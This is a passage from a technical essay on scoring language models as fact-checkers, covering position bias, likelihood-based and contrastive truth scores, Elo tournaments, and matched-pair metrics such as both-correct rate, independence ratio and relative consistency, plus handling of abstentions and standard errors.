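These figures don't show how often models miss medical falsehoods in general, because Kwok and colleagues kept only false answers that had fooled a GPT-4o judge. They argue that the difficulty lies in the pairs rather than in that judge, since the two Qwen models tended to fail on the same ones. The larger model failed on 79% of the pairs the smaller one failed on, compared with 59% of all pairs. But two models from one family may share weaknesses. Some pairs may also lack a clear right answer. When three people with biomedical training reviewed 120 pairs, they confirmed an error in 85.8% of the false versions, and most of the others contained additions that the evidence neither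 supported nor contradicted.

Kwok and colleagues also tested answers singly, and the results depended heavily on the evidence supplied with each answer. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "true" and "false" verdicts. GPT-4o scored 60.2 without evidence, 91.3 with the right passage and 47.2 with a wrong one.

Order affects newer models too. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* describes a method that shows a judge the same list of candidate answers in seven orders and combines the results. The method raised GPT-5.4's accuracy at picking the best answer from 86.00% to 91.33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.33% to 89.67%. Part of the gain may come from combining seven runs, which can help even when the order stays the same.

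### Why did models do worse side by side on ReFACT?

In theory, a forced choice should be easier than separate verdicts, because its expected accuracy equals AUROC, which is at least as high as balanced accuracy for any ROC curve that doesn't bend inwards. The results in *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß et al., 2026) seem to contradict this.

*ReFACT* (2025) uses 1,001 answers to science questions from r/AskScience, a moderated Reddit forum. A language model corrupted each answer by negating a statement or replacing a term, and at least two of three human reviewers had to approve the result. One answer explains how a frog lives in salt water by keeping its "osmotic equilibrium" with the sea. The corrupted version has "osmotic disequilibrium" instead.

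The models judged each version alone and also chose between the two. The expected accuracies below come from their verdicts on the versions judged alone, under the equal-variance model.

| Model | Accuracy singly | Expected side by side | Actual side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
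| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Three smaller models scored close to 0.50 both on claims presented singly and on claims presented side by side. Gemma-3-12B did better side by side, as the theory predicts, while the other five in the table did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that models compare answers superficially or trust whatever reads coherently. Position bias, scoring and prompting could also have contributed.

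#### Position bias

The 2025 version of *ReFACT* states that the two answers appeared in random order, but position bias could still lower accuracy. GPT-4o's side-by-side precision (0.73), recall (0.59) and F1 (0.53) are consistent with it picking the same position about 88% of the time. It would then have been right in about 98% of pairs with the correct answer in that position and 22% of the others. Removing the bias with the formula above gives an accuracy of about 74%, close to the expected 73%. This estimate is rough because it relies on a rate near 100%, but position bias could explain GPT-4o's entire fall in accuracy.

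Position bias does not explain every fall in accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B's figures also imply that it picked one position more than nine times in ten, but removing the bias leaves its accuracy at about 50%. Gemma-3-27B had only a mild position bias, and its accuracy would still be about 56% without it.

#### Scoring

Wang and colleagues emphasise F1, which for GPT-4o drops from 0.67 with single verdicts to 0.53 with side-by-side comparison. The two scores are calculated differently, as the single-verdict F1 treats "corrupted" as the positive verdict, while the side-by-side F1 seems to be an average over the possible answers, "A" and "B". A strong position bias lowers this average more than it lowers accuracy.

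For some models, the average F1 seems to include a third category, perhaps for replies that named neither answer. Gemma-3-12B's F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.48 even though its accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.71. An F1 of about 0.71 in two categories and zero in a third would average about 0.48. The scoring therefore explains some of the falls in F1, but not the falls in accuracy.

#### Prompting

With the single prompt, a model must answer "False" if any part of the text is inaccurate. With the side-by-side prompt, it must choose the correct answer by finding a small difference between two passages that usually exceed 100 words. Both prompts call for an analysis before the verdict but end with the words "Final Verdict:", which might lead a model to skip the analysis. This could do more harm when there are two passages to compare.

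Wang and colleagues tested other prompts only on claims judged singly, where worked examples and step-by-step reasoning mostly didn't help. The project's public files include the data but not the code that scored the replies, so outsiders can't easily check how unclear replies were scored. Running every pair in both orders, with a prompt that requires the model to compare the claims before choosing, would help separate the remaining explanations.

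### The same claims singly, in lists and in pairs

*On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, a 2026 workshop paper by Catalán Gris and Gerdes, reports the opposite pattern. They took 235 true statements about syntax from 11 journal articles and matched each with a false one. For example, one true statement is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an absolutive subject, and the false version replaces "absolutive" with "ergative". The researchers gave the statements to GPT-5.2 one at a time, in pairs and in lists of ten.

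| Presentation | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 52.0% | 92.3% | 72.1% |
| Lists of ten | 68.5% | 80.9% | 74.7% |
| Pairs, true claim first | – | – | 80.9% |
| Pairs, true claim second | – | – | 78.3% |

The lists made GPT-5.2 less inclined to answer "false" (c moved from −0.69 to −0.20) but did not improve its discrimination (d′ went from 1.48 to 1.36). Accuracy rose slightly because the threshold was better placed for a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. Unlike the single-claim prompt, the list prompt included an instruction to allow for competing linguistic theories, which may have made the model more willing to accept claims.

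Accuracy averaged about 80% when statements were shown in pairs, higher than the 72% for single statements but below the 85% that a d′ of 1.48 predicts. Accuracy was nearly the same in both orders, so position bias explains almost none of this shortfall. Catalán Gris and Gerdes warn against comparing the 80% directly with the 72%, because picking the better of two statements is easier than judging one.

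As a control, they also paired unrelated true statements, and GPT-5.2 chose the second statement 61% of the time, although it had done slightly better on true–false pairs when the right answer came first. Position bias can evidently vary with the kind of pair, so a tester can't measure it on one kind and subtract it from results on another.

### Raw likelihood and BrainBench

A tester can avoid position bias by scoring each claim separately. The simplest score is the probability that the model would produce the claim's exact words. For a claim of L tokens, y₁ to y_L, its logarithm is

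log q(y) = log q(y₁) + log q(y₂ | y₁) + … + log q(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

Long claims have low total log-probabilities because they contain more tokens, so researchers often use perplexity instead. Perplexity is exp(−log q(y)/L), where q(y) is the probability the model assigns to the claim and L is the number of tokens in it. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns a higher probability per token, on average.

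In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) used perplexity in a test called BrainBench. They altered the main result in each of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases" (*Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, 2024). Human experts saw both versions and chose the original. The models read each version separately, and the version with lower perplexity counted as their choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 experts.

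The models did much worse when they read only the altered sentences, so they must have used the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and an abstract's month of publication in 2023 made no difference. Models without assistant training did better than their chat versions.

A model can assign low perplexity to a claim without judging it true. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners. Which patterns they used matters if a test is meant to measure factual knowledge.

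Raw likelihood also depends on how common the wording is. The words before the city have the same probabilities in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", so they don't affect which claim scores higher. The probability of each city name depends partly on how common the name is, and "Sydney" could score higher because people write about it more.

### P(True) and the contrastive score

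To measure P(True), the tester gives the model a statement, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and records the probability of the answer "true", so the claim's own wording is not scored. Some probability may go to other words, so a normalised version divides the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If a preference for "false" multiplies the odds of that answer by the same factor for every claim, normalised P(True) still ranks the claims in the same order.

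Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, return to the claim's wording but score it twice. They place the claim once after a phrase such as "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the same phrase with "false". The contrastive score is

E(y) = [log q(y | "true" phrase) − log q(y | "false" phrase)] / L,

averaged over five pairs of phrases. A positive score means that the claim's words are more likely after the "true" phrase.

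If a common name raises both log-likelihoods by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes its effect. Srey and colleagues model each log-likelihood as the ideal value plus an error, ε₁ after the "true" phrase and ε₀ after the "false" phrase, so the error in the score is ε₁ − ε₀. If both errors have the same mean and variance σ², and their correlation is ρ, this difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. Experiments are needed to determine whether the errors of real models are this closely correlated.

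Srey and colleagues compared the scores on 6,085 statements in each of eight languages, using 12 small models with up to 14 billion parameters, each with and without assistant training. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | English | Hindi | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Contrastive score | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

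The difference between the log-likelihoods after the "true" and "false" phrases had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the "true" phrase alone and 0.60 for the "false" phrase alone. But this contrastive score was no better on average than normalised P(True).

Normalised P(True) did better than the contrastive score on models without assistant training, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.74. On assistant models using their usual chat format, the contrastive score did better, with 0.65 against 0.55. A tester who uses only one scoring method may therefore misjudge how much assistant training changed a model's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

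The contrastive score can also be converted into a probability that the claim is true:

P(true | y) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(E(y) + α))),

where α is the logarithm of the ratio of true to false claims in the test. The average gap between these probabilities and the actual share of true claims was 0.115, compared with 0.206 for normalised P(True). The gap was smallest in Hindi, at 0.06, but there nearly all the probabilities were close to 50%, which tells a user little. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% and left α at zero, the gap rose to as much as 0.4. Setting α to the correct value reduced it again without changing AUROC.

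Another experiment supports the idea that the difference between the two log-likelihoods carries the information about truth. Srey and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give Hindi statements the same contrastive scores as their English translations, without labels showing which statements were true. Its AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.57 to 0.71, but stayed at 0.57 when they instead trained it to match the two log-likelihoods separately.

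### Turning choices into an AUROC

A single forced choice does not give either claim a score, but a tester without access to word probabilities can still get scores by running a tournament. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. Each claim starts with a rating of about 1,000. The model compares two claims, and the one it considers more doubtful wins. (Yoon and colleagues asked for the better-supported item, which only reverses the ranking.) If the two ratings are e_A and e_B, the expected result for claim A is

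P = 1 / (1 + 10^((e_B − e_A)/400)),

and A's new rating is e_A + 32(w − P), where w is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses.

If both claims start at 1,000, P is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. If they meet again, the higher-rated claim would gain about 15 points by winning or drop about 17 by losing. After enough rounds, the ratings serve as doubt scores, and the tester can calculate AUROC from them as usual.

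The tournament has to include comparisons between claims from different pairs. If "The Sun is a star" is compared only with "The Sun is a planet", nothing links their ratings to those of claims about Jupiter. Yoon and colleagues found that AUROC levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds. With 200 claims, each round takes 100 comparisons, so that would be 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons, while there are 19,900 possible pairings. Pairing claims at random worked surprisingly well compared with more elaborate schedules.

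In one test, Yoon and colleagues had models judge whether abstracts of clinical trials supported particular claims. When the small model Llama-3.2-3B judged items singly, it labelled almost 98% of the supported claims as supported, but the reported figures imply that it did the same for about two-thirds of the others, and its accuracy was 49%. In the tournament it had an AUROC of 0.85, and with the best cut-off its accuracy was 82%. The model could therefore rank the claims fairly well, but was strongly biased towards answering "supported" when it judged them singly. The improvement is somewhat exaggerated, because they chose the best round and cut-off using the same items they reported results on.

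An AUROC from a tournament can be higher than the model's accuracy in individual choices, because each rating combines many comparisons and some of their errors cancel out. Randomizing the order of the claims in each comparison also cancels much of the position bias. With random order, if a model always picked the first claim, its ratings would reflect only chance and its AUROC would be close to 0.5.

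## Scoring matched pairs

Balanced accuracy, d′ and AUROC don't depend on which true claim is paired with which false one, so shuffling the pairs leaves their values unchanged. Pair scores show whether a checker's correct verdicts fall in the same pairs or in different ones.

### The four outcomes

When a checker judges each claim separately, a pair can turn out in four ways:

| | True claim labelled true | True claim labelled false |
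|---|---|---|
| **False claim labelled false** | Both correct (BC) | Both called false (FF) |
| **False claim labelled true** | Both called true (TT) | Both wrong (BW) |

The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in the top left cell. The idea comes from Gardner and colleagues, who gave a model credit for a contrast set only if it got every item right.

A program that always answers "false" puts every pair in the FF cell, and one that always answers "true" puts every pair in the TT cell, so each has a both-correct rate of zero. Random guessing with even odds gets each claim right half the time and both right ½ × ½ = 25% of the time. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), an early paper to report all four outcomes, included a random guesser, for which each outcome occurred in between 22.7% and 26.4% of pairs.

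The 25% figure applies only to a guesser that is equally likely to answer "true" or "false". A guesser that independently labels each claim "false" with probability q gets both claims in a pair right with probability q(1 − q), and both wrong with the same probability. At q = 0.9, each probability is 9%. A checker that leans heavily towards one verdict can therefore score below 25% even if it has some ability to tell true claims from false ones.

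Several recent models do exactly this when they look for security flaws in computer code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, paired functions that contained a flaw with their repaired versions and had models judge each function separately. If "flawed" takes the place of "false", these are four of the results on 1,000 pairs:

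| Model | BC | Both called flawed | Both called safe | BW | BC − BW | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 points | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 points | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 points | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 points | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 called 88% of the functions flawed. Random guessing at that rate would label both functions correctly in about 10% of pairs and reverse the labels in another 10%. GPT-5.2 got both right in 11.1% of pairs, barely more than chance, but reversed only 1.9%, so it could partly distinguish flawed functions from repaired ones. The small model Qwen3-8B had a higher both-correct rate than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reversed about six times as many pairs. F1 is a poor measure of this ability, since GPT-5.2 has the highest F1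 in the table and the lowest both-correct rate. Across seven models and six test sets, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 closely followed how often a model flagged both functions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and had little relation to the both-correct rate (0.16).

### What the two rates already determine

Let D be the detection rate and S the acceptance rate. Every both-correct pair contains a detected false claim and an accepted true one, so BC cannot be larger than D or S. It also has a lower limit. The checker errs on a share 1 − D of the false claims and a share 1 − S of the true ones. If no two errors fall in the same pair, they spoil (1 − D) + (1 − S) of the pairs, which leaves D + S − 1. Since a share cannot be negative,

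max(0, D + S − 1) ≤ BC ≤ min(D, S).

If getting one claim right has no connection with getting the other right, BC is D × S.

Checker A has a D of 0.90 and an S of 0.40, and checker B has 0.65 for both. If their 100 true and 100 false claims form 100 pairs, these are the possible results:

| | BC | FF | TT | BW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lowest BC | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| A, independent verdicts | 36 | 54 | 4 | 6 |
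| A, highest BC | 40 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| B, lowest BC | 30 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| B, independent verdicts | 42.25 | 22.75 | 22.75 | 12.25 |
| B, highest BC | 65 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

A accepts only 40 true claims, so it can get at most 40 pairs right, however many false claims it detects. A strong bias toward either answer limits the both-correct rate in this way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the lower of a model's two accuracies as its baseline, because the average can look good even when one accuracy is near 100% and the other near zero. The lower accuracy is 40% for A and 65% for B.

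### Why BC − BW needs no pairs

BC minus BW is 30 in every row of the table. This follows from the definitions. The detected false claims are in the BC and FF cells, and the accepted true claims are in the BC and TT cells, so

D = BC + FF and S = BC + TT.

The four shares add up to 1. Subtracting them from D + S gives

D + S − 1 = (BC + FF) + (BC + TT) − (BC + FF + TT + BW) = BC − BW.

D + S − 1 is Youden's J, which a tester can calculate without knowing which claims form a pair.

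Another common score gives a both-correct pair one point, a reversed pair none and a tie (FF or TT) half a point. The ties make up 1 − BC − BW of the pairs, so the score is

BC + ½(1 − BC − BW) = ½ + ½(BC − BW) = (D + S)/2,

which is exactly balanced accuracy.

Some papers present these quantities as pair scores. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system for finding flaws in code, reports BC − BW as a measure of pairwise discrimination and lists recall and the false-positive rate separately. When every function gets a verdict, BC − BW equals recall minus the false-positive rate.

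For a fixed set of verdicts, pairing gives one number beyond D and S. Given BC, the remaining outcomes are FF = D − BC, TT = S − BC, and BW = BC − (D + S − 1). With D and S fixed, BC depends only on how the errors are distributed among the pairs, so pairing doesn't change the number of errors or the balanced accuracy.

A higher BC is also not always better when D and S stay the same, because each additional both-correct pair comes with an additional reversed pair. Suppose an editor uses B to choose between two versions of a sentence and looks up the answer whenever B gives both versions the same label. In the lowest-BC case, the editor looks up 70 answers and B is right about the other 30, while in the highest-BC case, the editor looks up nothing and B picks the wrong version 35 times. Many editors would prefer B in the lowest-BC case, although its both-correct rate is less than half as high.

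### Euston's 200 mathematical pairs

A test on true and false mathematical statements provides a check on these formulas. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, also called Euston, on 3,026 pairs of statements, each pairing a statement from a research paper with a corrupted version of it. It then tested the model on 200 new pairs, each from a different paper. The model judged the true and false statements in each pair separately.

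Euston gave the two claims different verdicts in 82 of the 200 pairs (41%). It got both claims right in 69 of those (84.1%) and reversed them in the other 13. The remaining 118 pairs were ties. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives a score of (69 + 59)/200 = 64.0%.

Its balanced accuracy was 63.75%. The two figures should be identical, and the 0.25-percentage-point difference comes from one unreadable answer. Balanced accuracy counted that answer as wrong, while the pair score counted its pair as a tie and gave it half a point.

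The 84.1% is the most impressive of these numbers, but Cheng and colleagues warn that it is also the easiest to overstate, because Euston failed to separate 59% of the pairs. They interpret the 84.1% as a sign that the model has a useful signal for when it knows the answer. But most of that figure follows from Euston's detection rate of 79% and acceptance rate of 48.5%. A checker with the same two rates that judged each claim independently would give different verdicts on 49% of pairs and be right on 78% of those.

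Under the equal-variance model, Euston's two rates predict that it would find the false statement about 71% of the time if it saw both and had to choose. The 64.0% is not an estimate of this accuracy either, because a forced choice has no ties and a small difference in doubt can decide the answer.

### Three pairs and one threshold

Evaluating a model only on its verdicts can leave out much of the information in its truth scores. Suppose a model gives each claim a truth score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means less doubt, and labels a claim true if its score is at least 0.55.

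| Pair | Score of true claim | Score of false claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Both called true |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Both correct |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Both called false |

The true claim has the higher score in all three pairs, so the within-pair ranking accuracy is 100%. The model rejects two of the three false claims and accepts two of the three true ones, so its balanced accuracy is 67%. It judges both claims correctly in only one pair, so the both-correct rate is 33%.

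The pooled AUROC compares every true claim with every false claim, including those from other pairs. The true claim that scores 0.9 is above all three false claims, the one that scores 0.6 is above two, and the one that scores 0.3 is above one. The true claim therefore scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, or 67%.

Now suppose the threshold is 0.7. The model labels both claims in pair 1 true and everything else false. The both-correct rate falls to zero and balanced accuracy to 50%, while ranking accuracy and AUROC stay the same because the scores have not changed. A badly placed threshold can therefore lower the both-correct rate, as can poor discrimination.

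However, no single threshold gets more than one of the three pairs right, because each pair needs a different one. This could happen if the model gave higher truth scores to any claim about a familiar subject, whether true or false. Comparing claims within a pair cancels the effect of the subject. Someone who asks about a single headline has no matching claim to compare it with, so the effect remains and the pooled AUROC is the better guide.

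Researchers who test whether models can match images with captions have run into the same gap between ranking and stricter scores. In a typical test, each group has two images and two captions, and each caption fits one image. The usual score gives credit only if each correct match scores higher than both of the wrong matches that share its image or its caption. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argued that this score undercounts what models can do. They proposed giving credit whenever the two correct matches have a higher combined score than the two wrong ones:

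s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁,

where s₁₂, for example, is the score for image 1 with caption 2. On a test called Winoground, this raised GPT-4.1 from 69.75% to 91.38% and SigLIP-B16, a smaller model, from 10.25% to 67%.

Part of the increase occurs because the new rule is easier to satisfy by chance. Random scores satisfy it half the time, compared with one time in six for the strict rule. But SigLIP-B16 went from below chance to clearly above it, so the strict score did hide some ability. Like a forced choice, the new rule uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image, which a user may not know.

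Ranking accuracy can also mislead, because any clue that runs in the same direction in most pairs can produce a high value. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, the repaired function was the longer one in 87.5% of pairs, so a program could rank that many correctly by always calling the shorter function flawed. They trained probes on the internal activity of 67 models, and the median ranking accuracy was 78% on pairs of nearly equal length but only 55% on 125 pairs in which the repair had made the function shorter. The probes had largely learned to recognise the kind of code that repairs add.

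### The independence ratio

The independence ratio compares the both-correct rate with the value expected from independent verdicts:

R = BC / (D × S).

Zhang and Beheshti proposed this ratio in their study of errors in medical notes. A ratio below 1 means that the checker gets both claims in a pair right less often than its two rates would predict if the verdicts were unrelated. The possible range depends on the checker's response bias. Checker A's ratio can range from 0.83 to 1.11 and checker B's from 0.71 to 1.54, so a ratio of 0.8 is possible for B but not for A.

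Near-identical texts can push the ratio below 1 even when a model is very sensitive to the detail that decides a claim's truth, so a low ratio doesn't show that the model is insensitive to it. The two claims share a subject, most of their words and roughly the same length, all of which can affect how much doubt the model has. A tie is likely if these shared features produce enough doubt to put both claims above the threshold, or so little that both fall below it.

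The equal-variance model shows how large this effect can be. Let r be the correlation between the doubts about the two claims in a pair, apart from the effect of truth. The difference between the two doubts has a mean of d′ and a variance of 2(1 − r), so

ranking accuracy = Φ(d′ / √(2(1 − r))).

With r = 0, this is the usual formula for AUROC. For checker B, with a d′ of 0.77, it gives these results:

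| Correlation (r) | Ranking accuracy | Both-correct rate | Independence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 42% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 35% | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 30% | 0.72 |

B's detection rate, acceptance rate and pooled AUROC are the same in all three rows. As the correlation rises, B becomes much better at identifying the false claim in a pair, but its independence ratio falls.

Knowledge that applies to both claims in a pair has the opposite effect and raises the ratio. Suppose B has learned the fact behind 30% of the pairs and judges both claims in those pairs correctly, but guesses independently, with even odds, on each claim in the rest. Its detection and acceptance rates are still 65%, but its both-correct rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%, and the ratio is 1.12. A real model probably has both kinds of dependence, and the ratio reflects only their net effect.

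Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of 68 models gave the two functions in a pair the same answer more often than they would have if the verdicts were independent. They conclude that the verdicts depend on the code the two functions share. The high number of ties supports this conclusion. Ties don't show whether the models also respond to the repair, but BC − BW does. It was clearly above zero for 30 of the models, so these responded to both the shared code and the repair. For another 37, it was too close to zero to rule out chance.

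### Relative consistency

A more accurate model will usually get more pairs right, so comparing both-correct rates partly compares accuracies. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, proposed a score called relative consistency that takes accuracy into account. It is the chance that a model with the same number of right answers, scattered at random, would get no more pairs right than the model being tested.

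Suppose a test has n pairs and the model judges a of the 2n claims correctly. The number of ways to choose which claims it gets right is

M(a) = C(2n, a),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The number of ways that leave exactly c pairs both correct is

m(c, a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c).

The first factor chooses the c both-correct pairs. They use up 2c right answers, and the other a − 2c must go to different pairs, which the second factor chooses. The third factor decides which claim is the right one in each of those pairs. Relative consistency is then

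RC(c, a) = [m(0, a) + m(1, a) + … + m(c, a)] / M(a),

where any impossible count contributes zero.

For example, two right answers can be arranged across two pairs in C(4, 2) = 6 ways. Two of these arrangements put both right answers in the same pair, and four put them in different pairs. A model that gets neither pair fully right therefore has a relative consistency of 4/6, or 67%, and a model that gets one pair fully right has 100%.

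Johnson and Marasović illustrate the score with two models tested on 100 pairs:

| | Claims right | Pairs both correct | Expected if scattered at random | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 130 of 200 (65%) | 45 | 42.1 | 93.0% |
| Model 2 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 55 | 56.2 | 37.1% |

Model 2 is better on both ordinary measures, and Johnson and Marasović agree that it is the one to use. But given each model's accuracy, Model 2 gets slightly fewer pairs right than expected, while Model 1 gets more. This difference matters mainly to researchers who want to know whether a training method made a model more consistent or only more accurate.

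Relative consistency can distinguish between models with nearly equal both-correct rates. Johnson and Marasović recalculated some of Gardner and colleagues' results and found a both-correct rate of 17.3% for a model that parses sentences and 17.6% for one that answers questions about a text. The parser got 55.3% of the individual items right, and the question-answering model got 40.1%. Their relative consistencies were about 0% and 97.8%, respectively.

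The formula assumes that all items are equally difficult, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge. Response bias breaks this assumption because it makes one kind of claim harder than the other. A and B both have 130 right answers out of 200. If their verdicts are independent, B gets about 42 pairs right and has a relative consistency of 57%, while A gets 36 and has a relative consistency of about 0.5%. Even if A reached its maximum of 40 pairs, it would score only 24%. A low value can therefore result from a model favouring one verdict, rather than from how its errors are related within pairs.

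Relative consistency also depends on the number of pairs. If the two models in the table kept their percentages on 1,000 pairs, the first would score above 99.9% and the second about 2%. The score measures how unusual a both-correct rate is for a given accuracy, not how far the rate is from its expected value. Giving the actual and expected rates next to the score keeps readers from confusing the two.

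### Which scores to report together

The counts of the four outcomes are the most useful figures to publish. Readers can use them to calculate the detection and acceptance rates, balanced accuracy, F1, the independence ratio and relative consistency. They can't recover the counts from those measures, as the range of 30% to 65% for B shows. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend reporting all four counts, along with BC − BW and the values for a coin with the same bias as the model.

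If doubt scores are available, within-pair ranking accuracy and pooled AUROC help to explain a low both-correct rate:

| Both-correct rate | Pooled AUROC | Ranking accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The threshold is badly placed |
| Low | Low | High | Doubt varies more between subjects than between true and false claims, or a clue gives the pairs away |
| Low | Low | Low | The model cannot tell the claims apart |

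The independence ratio and relative consistency are optional. Neither can replace the detection and acceptance rates, because a checker that guesses could have an independence ratio of 1.

### Counting abstentions and unreadable answers

All these formulas assume that every claim gets a verdict of "true" or "false". In practice, a model's response may be "I don't know" or a refusal, may hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, or may give the verdict in a form that the scoring program cannot read. The rule for counting these responses can affect the score more than the model's judgement does.

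Before its extra training, the model that became Euston gave no readable verdict on 38% of the statements. Its balanced accuracy could be any of these:

| Treatment of unreadable answers | Balanced accuracy or equivalent pair score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 29.5% |
| Leave them out (accuracy on the rest) | 47.6% |
| Count pairs without two different verdicts as ties | 48.0% |
| Count them as "true" verdicts | 49.75% |
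| Count them as right (the highest possible value) | 67.5% |

The first figure is far below what guessing would score, mainly because the model often failed to finish its answers. Cheng and colleagues attribute about 18 points of Euston's 34-point improvement to learning to end with a readable verdict, and the other 16 to better judgement.

How to score refusals depends on what the score is for. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) counts a model's refusals to write a persuasive text as zero, so the score describes the model as people would encounter it. Excluding refusals would describe the model only when it does the task. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable answers as wrong, so that every model is scored on the same questions and none can gain by skipping difficult ones.

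Medical researchers face the same problem with inconclusive scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* advises against dropping them, since the remaining patients may be those with unusually clear results. It recommends adding a third row to the two-by-two table for inconclusive results and counting each one as an error, a rule known as "intention to diagnose". *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied this rule to ChatGPT's classifications of 300 masses as benign or malignant, and also reported results without the inconclusive answers. Reporting two scores works well for matched pairs too. The main score doesn't count a pair with a missing verdict as both correct, and the second score covers only pairs with two verdicts.

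When a model can answer "unsure", the acceptance rate is no longer one minus the false-alarm rate, so the main score has to use the acceptance rate itself. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, ChatGPT was unsure about most of the true headlines, so its balanced accuracy was only 52.5% with unsure answers counted as wrong. Using one minus the false-alarm rate as the acceptance rate would raise that figure to 85%, because every unsure answer on a true headline would count as an acceptance.

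An "I don't know" contains some information about doubt, which an unreadable answer may not. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* makes a similar distinction between test results that fall between positive and negative and results that nobody can interpret. If a model labels the false claim false and answers "I don't know" to the true one, the pair does not count as both correct, but testers can give credit in the ranking accuracy because the model has ranked the claims in the right order. They have no such reason to place an unreadable answer between "true" and "false".

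Refusals are a separate case because the company that runs a model may block an answer before the model has judged anything. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether AI judges change their verdicts when a tester rewords the prompt, records verdicts, refusals and malformed answers separately. It counts malformed answers as disagreements. Its main score leaves out refusals, but it also gives a figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement. If refusals counted as verdicts, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score for consistency.

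Some answers are unreadable because of how the test is run. Cichoń and Dmitruk's scoring program missed about 14% of Ministral-3-8B's verdicts because the model often put them in bold type. A more tolerant program raised the measured both-correct rate from 8.3% to 11.4%. Length limits can also cause unreadable answers. GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers when limited to 1,024 tokens, but always gave one when allowed 32,768.

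Another language model used to interpret the answers can still misread them. When Cichoń and Dmitruk had Grok 4.3 interpret 86 empty answers, it reported "not vulnerable" for every one. A tester should therefore remove empty answers before giving the rest to the model, and report how many were removed for true claims and for false claims.

Counting abstentions as errors also assumes that every claim has an answer the model could be expected to give. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which one member lacks the information needed to answer, so abstaining on that member counts as correct.

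## Sampling error, prompt changes and comparisons between models

A score on matched pairs depends partly on which pairs the tester chose. The resulting variation is called sampling error, and the standard error measures its typical size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the usual assumption that the test items are a random sample from a much larger population of possible items.

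### Standard errors for pair scores

The verdicts on the two claims in a pair tend to be related, so a test with 286 pairs has 286 independent observations, not 572, and the standard error has to be calculated from pairs.

For a both-correct rate p on n pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). In Zhang and Beheshti's study of clinical notes, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had a both-correct rate of 42.3% on 286 pairs, which gives

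√(0.423 × 0.577 / 286) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

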